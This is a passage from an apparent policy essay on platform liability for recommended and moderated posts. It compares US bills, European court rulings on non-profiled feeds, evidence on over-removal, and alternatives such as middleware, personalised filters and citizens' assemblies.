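When the senators previewed the bill, they talked about removing protection whenever algorithms "amplify content that caused harm", according to FIRE, which opposes the proposal. The final text is narrower because it requires a lack of reasonable care. A company that breaks this duty loses its main Section 230 protection, but the bill doesn't specify whether that applies only to the injured person's lawsuit. PolicyRisk's *Algorithm Accountability Act* assumes that it does. Read literally, the bill might also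 leave the company unprotected against the doctor's libel suit. The bill also bars "the Commission", presumably the Federal Communications Commission, from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. That ban doesn't cover private lawsuits, which are the bill's main means of enforcement.

The doctor would do better under the *Big Tech Accountability Act* (2026), which Representative Jim McGovern introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in September. A service that uses personal information to choose who sees a post would lose Section 230's protection for publishing other people's posts. Nearly every personalised feed does this, so the doctor would need only an ordinary libel case. A service would also lose the protection if it acted "knowingly, recklessly or negligently" in helping misinformation to spread. Much misinformation is lawful and would remain so under the bill's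 civil provisions, but the company would lose its quickest way to end a lawsuit. Other sections would create new crimes, including using targeting to help spread certain false information about government services.

An earlier Senate bill was much narrower. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Luján Introduces Legislation to Hold Tech Platforms Accountable for Algorithmic Promotion*, it would have removed protection only when software amplified content directly relevant to certain cases, such as those about interference with civil rights.

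*AI as a Public Good*, a framework the Forum on Information and Democracy published for governments in 2024, would make it easier to win a case against a company over its moderation or recommendation software. The company would be liable if it failed in its duties to reduce risks, be transparent and take care, and it would have to prove that it had met them. The Forum rejects strict liability for moderation because companies have to choose between removing too much and missing too much. It recommends strict liability for targeting people by characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion, a practice it would also ban.

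The framework would also presume platforms are liable for illegal posts they host, unless they prove they took a long list of precautions. It would make companies liable if they gave users no clear and predictable way to appeal a moderation decision, which could help the woman.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who may sue | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset Section 230 Act | whatever existing law requires | anyone with a claim under existing law | none | introduced in December 2025 |
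| Algorithm Accountability Act | negligence | people who suffer bodily injury, or their legal representatives | newest-first feeds, the first results of a search, platforms with under a million users | introduced in both chambers in November 2025 |
| Big Tech Accountability Act (changes to Section 230) | whatever existing law requires | anyone with a claim under existing law | search results that would be the same for everyone | introduced in September 2026 |
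| Forum's framework | fault that the company must disprove, with strict liability for some targeting | people or groups who suffer harm | companies that prove they met their duties | advice to governments, with no legal force |

Quiver Quantitative's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

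The proposal closest to becoming law covers only child sexual abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that it would let victims sue platforms that "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly" promoted or facilitated the abuse. Senators have put it in an amendment to the annual defence bill, and *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) says a vote is likely in the second week of December. Mullin, who writes for EFF, thinks the proposal threatens encrypted messaging, because a service that can't read its users' messages might have to persuade a court that encrypting them wasn't reckless.

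Congress is also divided over a broader duty of care towards children. Several senators called a package passed by the House "toothless", and a Senate committee then advanced its own bills in August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Why a company might remove lawful posts

A simple model shows why critics expect wider liability to hurt lawful speech. Suppose a platform earns *b* from a post and would lose *L* if a court held the post unlawful. If the company thinks the chance of this is *p*, it saves money by removing the post when

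*pL* > *b*.

If each post earns a company one cent and losing a case over a post would cost it $10,000, the company removes any post with more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to that loss.

Suppose a company hosts a million posts, each with a two-in-a-million chance of being unlawful. The posts earn the company $10,000 in total, but their expected legal cost is $20,000. The company is financially better off deleting all of them, although about 999,998 are lawful.

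Legal fees make this worse. If defending a case costs $100,000, and the company can't recover the money when it wins, a one-in-ten-million chance of being sued is enough to justify removing a post worth one cent to the company. This is why early dismissal matters so much to Techdirt.

The model exaggerates the incentive to remove posts. A platform that deleted millions of harmless posts would lose users, so each removal costs it more than a cent, and most people who could sue don't. But software can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, so a cautious company may restrict whole subjects, such as accusations against named people or videos of the police.

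Lawmakers could also discourage wrongful removals by making companies pay for them too. If the company paid an average of $1 in compensation for each lawful post it removed, the threshold for removal would rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent a general rule of this kind.

### The harm that a company can leave out

Without liability, *L* is zero and the company has no legal reason to remove anything. Suppose the platform earns $5 for every thousand views of the accusation against the doctor, or $10,000 in total, and the doctor loses $300,000 because patients leave. Showing the accusation is profitable for the platform but causes a large loss for society. Economists call the doctor's loss an externality, a cost that falls on somebody who had no part in the decision.

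Making the company liable can correct this. If it thought it had a 50% chance of having to pay the full $300,000, it would expect to lose $150,000 by showing the accusation, so it would have a strong reason to stop. A lawsuit against the author wouldn't change how the company ranks the next post.

Lawful speech has the opposite problem, because most of its value also goes to other people, while the platform would pay the whole cost of a mistake. Suppose the arrest video earns the platform $500, and the platform sees a 1% chance of losing $100,000 over it. It would remove the video to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, even if the video's help in stopping police abuse were worth far more to the public.

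Companies that pay for none of the harm from unlawful posts spread too many of them, but making companies pay for all of that harm can still lead them to remove too much lawful speech. The size of each effect depends on exactly what companies are liable for.

### If only recommending is risky

Suppose the company is liable only when it recommends an unlawful post, and not when it stores the post or shows it to the author's followers. It can then avoid the risk without deleting anything. It compares *pL* with *r*, the extra money it earns by showing the post to strangers:

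*pL* > *r*.

If strangers account for 0.8 cents of the one cent, the company stops recommending the post when the risk is above 0.8 in a million. It therefore restricts slightly more posts than before, but all of them stay online.

This suits the doctor fairly well, since the accusation would reach a few hundred people instead of two million. It is worse for the woman if she has only 200 followers, because nearly everyone who might watch her video is a stranger. People who aren't already well known depend most on recommendations, while a newspaper with five million followers could post the same video and still reach a large audience.

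Public Knowledge predicts that liability for recommendations would make platforms remove far more posts, which would especially silence marginalised communities. Under the Algorithm Accountability Act, removal is less likely than Public Knowledge suggests, because newest-first feeds are exempt and platforms could switch to them instead. But Public Knowledge could still be right about who would suffer, since people without large followings would lose most of their audience if platforms switched.

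### If only unreasonable design is risky

Under a negligence rule, a judge or jury doesn't ask whether one post should have stayed up. They ask whether the company should have built or run its system differently. The classic test comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented:

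cost of the precaution < expected harm prevented.

Suppose a platform could lower the ranking weight on replies when a post accuses a named person. This would cost $2 million a year in lost advertising and prevent 100 false accusations from spreading, each of which would do $50,000 of damage. The platform would be negligent not to take this precaution, because it would prevent $5 million of harm, more than it costs.

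The company could also pay people to check every accusation before recommending it. Suppose this would cost another $80 million and prevent 200 more false accusations, which would have caused $10 million in harm. Under a negligence rule, the company doesn't have to do this, and it owes the 200 victims nothing if its other precautions were reasonable. Strict liability would compensate them, but it would also give the company a reason to suppress any post that looked risky.

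The calculation also depends on whether the court counts the loss of lawful speech. The lower weight on replies would make many true accusations less visible, along with much criticism that is neither true nor false. If this cost authors and readers $4 million, the total cost of the precaution would be $6 million, which is more than the harm it prevents. A court that counted only the company's lost advertising revenue would still require the change. The Algorithm Accountability Act doesn't specify which costs to include.

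Negligence verdicts are also harder to predict than the legal standard suggests. After someone has died, a jury may find it hard to believe that the death wasn't foreseeable. A company that doesn't know what a jury will consider negligent may take extra precautions, and some of these will hide lawful posts. Under the Algorithm Accountability Act, for example, a company might well hide videos of police violence because an angry viewer might attack an officer.

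But a negligence case requires the company to explain which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, an advantage for accountability that the model omits. This works only if a court hears the explanation. According to Mollenkamp, the law professor Myriam Gilles told senators that a right to sue which ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only".

### What happens when someone complains

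Knowledge-based liability is the easiest standard to study, because American copyright law has used a version of it since 1998. A service that wants protection from copyright claims has to remove material quickly after a valid complaint.

For their 2016 study *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined more than 1,800 removal requests, chosen at random from about 108 million sent over six months, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the requests, the material didn't match the work that the sender claimed to own, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the whole collection. In 28.4%, features of the request raised clear questions about its validity.

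The study shows that a complaint is weak evidence that content is unlawful. The study doesn't measure how often Google wrongly removed links, because the researchers examined the requests and not Google's responses. Most of the senders were companies that used software to find copies, so the error rate may differ for complaints about libel or harassment.

Other researchers have tested services by sending them flawed complaints. In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. She then complained about it on behalf of an invented society, and seven providers removed it. Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven services in India in 2011, and six removed more than the law required.

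These experiments are direct evidence of over-removal, since the researchers knew the complaints were invalid. They also fit the model, because a provider earned almost nothing from one customer's page and had little reason to risk a lawsuit over it. But the samples are tiny and old, and a large platform with its own lawyers might resist such complaints more often.

Newer laws create a similar incentive. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives American platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. Public Knowledge objects that the act has no safeguards against complaints made in bad faith. Victims urgently need these images removed, so the case for accepting some mistaken removals is stronger here than for copyright.

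### Germany's deadlines and fines

Germany's network enforcement law, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. Platforms with more than two million users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within a week. Fines for companies could reach €50 million. The DSA replaced most of the law in 2024.

Critics expected platforms to delete almost everything that anyone reported. The companies' own reports for the first half of 2018 don't support this:

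| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

The platforms left most of the reported items online. One reason may be that the law punished companies for systematic failures rather than single wrong decisions, so the expected fine for any one post was small. That made the law closer to a negligence rule for the whole system than to strict liability for each post.

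These figures don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, so they can't settle the matter. Facebook's number was low partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. Platforms could also remove posts under their own rules without counting them as removals under the law.

A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, seems to point the other way. Its researchers collected comments from some of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, noted which later disappeared, and had legal experts assess the legality of a sample. In the German samples, 99.7% of deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of deleted YouTube comments were lawful.

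That result doesn't show that the law caused the deletions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted each comment. Platforms also remove lawful spam and insults in countries that have no such law. In the Swedish samples, about 95% of the deleted comments were lawful.

The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied the law's effect on people who were not party to the posts by comparing changes in hate crimes between towns with more and less far-right social media use. For each standard deviation of additional far-right use, the law reduced crimes against refugees by about 1%. This effect is small, and the estimate assumes that the towns would otherwise have followed similar trends. It is still evidence that *L* can protect third parties, but the study can't show how much lawful speech was lost.

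### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

The United States has narrowed Section 230 once before for a particular kind of harm. A 2018 law known as FOSTA let more victims of sex trafficking sue websites and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its American personals section within days of the vote in Congress, before the president had signed the bill. "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services," it explained. Most people who used the section were not trafficking anyone, but Craigslist closed all of it because it couldn't reliably identify the few advertisements that might be unlawful. The advertisements were also free to post, so Craigslist had little revenue to justify even a small risk of prosecution.

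The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed prosecutions and interviewed officials. It reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged anyone with the new crime only once, partly because older laws already worked. It also found that much of the market had moved to sites based abroad, which made it harder for American police to gather evidence. These findings don't show how many crimes the law deterred.

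Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for *Erased*, a 2020 report by the group Hacking//Hustling. About 72% said their finances had become less stable since the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample. The authorities had also seized Backpage, a major site for such advertisements, days before the law took effect, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

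### The doctor's claim and the officers' threat

The evidence comes from different subjects and laws, but it gives the model some support. Services complied most readily with claims over specific material that earned them almost nothing. German platforms rejected most complaints under a law that penalised systematic failure. Nobody has yet measured the effects of liability that depends on recommending content. The EU may provide the first large test, now that the Coyote ruling threatens the exemption for ranked feeds.

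The case for repeal is therefore weak. Repeal would let people like the doctor sue, but judges would have to invent the limits of liability while companies guessed at them. A negligence duty for the design of recommender systems would be safer, particularly if courts had to take into account the lawful speech that a precaution would suppress.

To help the doctor, such a duty would have to cover damage to reputation as well as bodily injury. But the police officers in the woman's video could then sue over their reputations too, a problem none of the bills resolves. They should lose, because her account is true, but the platform could avoid the cost of defending the case by no longer recommending the video. Most American states already have laws that let judges quickly dismiss meritless suits over speech on public matters, and these laws often make the losing claimant pay the other side's legal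 fees. Congress could attach a similar procedure to a new duty. The platform would then have less to fear from the officers, while the doctor, who could show early on that the accusation was false, would still get a hearing.

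## Which proposals would take control away from the platform?

Some proposals would give users, outside ranking services, public authorities or citizens chosen by lottery part of the platform's control over which posts people see. A platform that only had to compensate the doctor in Case B would still decide which posts two million people see.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Article 27 requires platforms to let people switch between versions directly and easily from the place where they see the recommendations. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues in a complaint against YouTube that Article 27 also covers the version without profiling.

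Meta had little reason to make it easy to switch to a non-profiled feed. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom (2025) points out that a profiled feed lets Meta show more advertisements based on people's interests and behaviour. Meta hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned them to the profiled feed at the start of each session.

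Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election. On 2 October, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to remember each user's choice and make the option easy to find. Fabbri writes in *Ineffective by design* that the court thought making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue". The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that the order covered only users in the Netherlands.

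Meta argued that the order should end after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to make the changes. One day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so Dutch voters went to the polls without the redesign. Meta introduced it on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling. Most Dutch users can now choose a feed of posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and the apps keep that choice.

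In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach if it disobeyed for 100 days at €100,000 a day. The court did not consider the features that people lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim about them. Meta could therefore obey the order and still make the alternative feed less convenient. The company told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the DSA and would contest the ruling in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

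### Two menus on TikTok

Eight days after the Amsterdam appeal ruling, a court in Bamberg, Germany, decided a similar case about a video website. The published judgment, *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (OLG Bamberg, 2026), leaves out the company's name, but *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules* (Brandstätter, 2026) identifies it as TikTok.

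To turn off profiling, TikTok users had to right-click a video, choose "Manage feeds" and flip a switch. The judges accepted that this was direct, because the menu opened from the video itself, but they didn't think it was easy. Each video also had a menu behind three dots, where most people would look first. That menu offered "Not interested", which changes future recommendations, but no way to turn off profiling. The judges thought TikTok could have added the option without overloading a menu of three items.

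The same judgment could help the doctor in Case B. TikTok's reporting menu had many categories, including "Hate and harassment", but only "Report illegal content" started the formal procedure under the DSA. Users had to scroll down to find it, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*. A doctor who chose "Hate and harassment" couldn't leave the contact details TikTok would need to send its decision and explain how to challenge it. The court ordered TikTok to change both menus. TikTok says it has appealed, according to MLex's *TikTok appeals German ruling on recommender system under EU Digital Services Act*.

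In July, the Bamberg court also ruled in a case against Amazon that a platform that explains its main ranking parameters must show how much weight each one has, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2026), Bavaria's legal database. If the weights vary, the platform must at least explain how the system sets them. Under this reading of the DSA, it would not be enough for a platform to write that replies count for more than likes. Brandstätter (2026) reported that the court allowed Amazon to appeal.

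### What people see after they switch

There is little public evidence of how many people turn off profiling. In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, but people don't always do what they say in surveys. In August 2025, the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help find out how often users switch.

Suppose 20% of the people who read the accusation against the doctor had already switched to a feed of accounts they follow, and none followed its author. About 1.6 million people would still have seen it. The doctor can change only their own feed, which doesn't affect what patients read.

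A feed without profiling may still rank posts by popularity rather than date, since that requires no information about the viewer. When TikTok introduced its version, people who turned off personalisation got popular videos, according to CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU's Digital Services Act*. A lie that many people are arguing about might therefore do well in such a feed too.

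Feeds that list the newest posts first have mixed effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in political attitudes.

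Switching off a ranked feed may also come too late to undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from a newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some issues. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off.

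None of these options would help the woman in Case A, because the platform removed her video from every feed.

### Ranking by someone else

Users could have more choice if other organisations could rank and filter the posts they see. In 2020, a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this for the large platforms and called the outside software "middleware". A user might choose a feed curated by a newspaper, a church or a university while staying on the same network.

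Bluesky already works somewhat like this. The operator of an outside feed runs a server that reads the network's public posts. When someone opens the feed, Bluesky gets a list of post identifiers from that server, fetches the posts, leaves out any it has removed, and displays the rest. Other services, called labellers, attach tags such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users who subscribe to a labeller choose whether to hide the tagged posts, see a warning or ignore the tag.

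Bluesky's own moderation still applies in its official app, so a labeller can hide more posts for its subscribers but can't restore one that Bluesky has taken down. If Bluesky removed the woman's video, she would have to appeal to Bluesky. If a labeller wrongly tagged the video but Bluesky left it up, everyone who didn't subscribe to that labeller could still see it.

On other platforms, outsiders can reorder a feed after it reaches the user's browser. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American election campaign, using a browser extension and a language model. For ten days, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. X did not have to cooperate, but such extensions don't work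 in phone apps, where many people read their feeds.

A platform can also act against people who build tools that give users more control. In 2021, Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay over a browser extension that emptied people's feeds by unfollowing everyone for them. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman later asked an American court to confirm that he could release a similar tool, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't built it yet.

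Outside services raise three further problems:

- **Privacy:** Bluesky posts are public, but a service that ranked someone's Facebook feed would need to read posts that friends had shared only with that person. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about users' friends. One of them, a personality quiz, supplied the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica with data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it.
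- **Cost:** Platforms pay for moderation with advertising, but an outside service may have only donations. It might also have to repeat work that the platform has already done, in many languages. In 2024, Leonhard Balduf and colleagues found that a single hosting service ran most of Bluesky's custom feeds, so users who leave one company's ranking may come to depend on another small group of people.
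- **Accountability:** If an outside feed spread the accusation in Case B, the doctor would have to find its operator, who might be a volunteer in another country. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the operator as well as the platform.

European law is less settled. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) argues that the Frankfurt judges in the Finanzfluss case misunderstood Bluesky's feeds, but that their reasoning about user control could still be useful for open networks. If a platform kept its hosting exemption because users chose an outside feed, the doctor could have to seek compensation from a feed operator with no money.

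### A filter for each reader

A filter could also learn what each person finds offensive. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PRISM. It scores a post on ten scales, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation, and keeps a separate threshold for each user on each scale. A language model assesses the post while instructed to act as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist. If the assessments differ, the model can also imitate the user. PRISM then decides whether to hide the post.

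When a user hides a post that scored below the threshold *t*, PRISM lowers the threshold to

(1 − α)*t* + α*s*,

where *s* is the post's score and α determines how fast the system learns. Suppose the threshold for insults is 0.5 and the user hides a post that scored 0.2. For a new user, α is about 0.3, so the threshold falls to about 0.41. After 100 ratings α is 0.1, and the same action would lower the threshold only to 0.47.

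The researchers tested PRISM on social media comments that thousands of people had already rated for hatefulness. They built profiles from 100 of these people and checked 1,702 of the system's decisions against the ratings. PRISM's F1 score, which is high when a filter catches what people object to without hiding much else, was 81.5 out of 100, compared with 61.8 for a filter that treated everyone the same.

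BERTweet, an older model without personalisation, had scored 80.5 on the same collection of comments, which makes PRISM's result less impressive. The two tests were set up differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the filter that PRISM easily outperformed may have been weak.

PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that people considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the other 950, about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance because they think seeing hateful material usually does more harm than missing something harmless. That may be true for someone who is tired of abuse. But if a news reader used a violence filter with a similar error rate, it could easily hide the woman's arrest video, and neither she nor the reader would know.

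Personal filters don't help the doctor either. PRISM estimates whether a post will offend a particular reader, but the accusation harms the doctor because readers believe it.

### Does choice shift the blame to users?

If people can choose their own feeds and filters, a company may tell anyone who complains that they should have changed their settings. Gajewska and colleagues share Lazar's worry that victims would have to police the abuse they receive, and add that this could further exhaust people already worn out by that abuse.

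As safeguards, they suggest that the platform still remove severe abuse for everyone, with personal filters handling only posts that depend heavily on context, and that users be able to subscribe to a profile made by an organisation they trust. Subscribers wouldn't have to read and rate hateful posts to train a filter.

The law can also hold a platform to its duties whatever settings it offers. The European Commission issued its preliminary November findings against TikTok's default feed even though EU users can turn off personalisation. The findings cover both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures to reduce it. If the Commission's view prevails, TikTok can't defend its default feed merely by saying that users could have switched away from it.

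This answers the objection as long as regulators keep judging the default. Most people will probably never change it, and the people a post is about can't change it for everyone else.

### Separate tools for unlawful speech

In *Separation of Functions for AI* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2020), two legal scholars propose taking a different decision away from the company, namely which posts are unlawful. They argue that platforms use the same data, labels and software to enforce the law and to hold people's attention, so a label made for one purpose can affect the other. A recommender might tag a lawful video as extremist to find viewers for it, and the removal system might then take it down because of the tag. Conversely, if the removal system labels a post "borderline", the recommender might show it to the people most likely to be radicalised by it.

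Elkin-Koren and Perel would require platforms to install an independent tool that looks only for unlawful posts. It would run inside the platform's systems, so the company wouldn't have to send users' data elsewhere. It could learn from decisions by courts or by moderators at non-profit organisations such as libraries and universities. The company would keep its own software for enforcing its terms and ranking posts.

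Each new post would go through both systems:

| Public tool | Company's software | Result | Who should explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the post unlawful | makes no difference | the post comes down | the public authority and whoever runs the tool |
| finds it lawful | finds that it breaks the company's terms | the company may remove it | the company |
| finds it lawful | finds no violation | the company ranks it | the company |

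In Case A, the public tool should classify the video as lawful, but the company's classifier could still remove it for breaking the rule on violent content. The woman would at least know that the law had not required the removal. To get such videos taken down, the police would have to change a public standard that she could challenge in court, although they could still put private pressure on the company.

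Elkin-Koren and Perel go further in an example about copyright. YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted material in people's videos and lets the copyright owners earn money from it. An independent tool would check whether each matched video broke the law, and YouTube could not remove a video that the tool found lawful. A similar rule for all speech would protect the woman, but it would also protect lawful spam, and in the United States it would probably violate the First Amendment.

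The tool would do little for the doctor at first, because software can't determine from the text of an accusation whether it is true. Until a court ruled the accusation unlawful, the company's recommender could keep promoting it. After the ruling, the tool could find copies of it.

Separation could also make enforcement less accurate. The tool might not have data on how fast a post was spreading or who was watching it, which can help reveal what coded language means. Elkin-Koren and Perel accept some loss of accuracy to protect users' privacy. They leave open who would own what the tool learns from a platform's data, and they expect companies to install it only if the law makes them.

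A shared public tool would also give the state a more powerful way to censor speech. If every platform had to use it, one mistake or one repressive law could get a post removed from all of them at once. Elkin-Koren and Perel hope that several organisations will build competing tools. Outsiders would need to be able to test these tools, and people whose posts are removed would need a quick way to appeal.

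### Rules chosen by citizens

Under that plan, most cases would still depend on the company's own terms. The public could help write those terms through a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. The assembly hears from experts, discusses a question and makes recommendations. A platform council is a standing body of outsiders, such as journalists, lawyers and campaigners, that advises on a company's rules or reviews its decisions.

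Facebook once let its users vote on changes to some of its policies. The result was binding only if at least 30% of users took part, which by December 2012 meant about 300 million people. That month, about 669,000 people voted on a plan that included abolishing the voting system. About 88% opposed it, but turnout was far below the minimum, so Facebook went ahead.

An assembly avoids the turnout problem because a few hundred people can represent everyone else. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. By the end, most participants supported giving platform owners access to video recordings from members-only spaces to deal with harassment. But Meta chose the subject and could ignore the advice.

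Germany gave an outside body more power under NetzDG, its former law on unlawful posts. From 2020, companies could send difficult cases to panels of lawyers run by FSM, a self-regulation organisation, and had to accept their decisions. The panels only applied laws passed by parliament, so they didn't set rules for lawful speech. Companies also decided which cases to send.

Public participation may not make people accept decisions they dislike. Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of ordinary users. But whether they agreed with a decision mattered more to them than who had made it.

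An assembly would be most useful for questions that engineers can't settle by measurement, such as where to set a classifier's threshold for violent videos. Citizens could also decide whether footage of the police should stay up behind a warning, and whether a platform should recommend accusations against named people before anyone has checked them.

These decisions would give the woman and the doctor a public rule to cite, but an assembly usually disbands after making its recommendations. If the platform then broke that rule, a regulator or court would still have to make it restore the video, stop promoting the accusation or pay for the harm.
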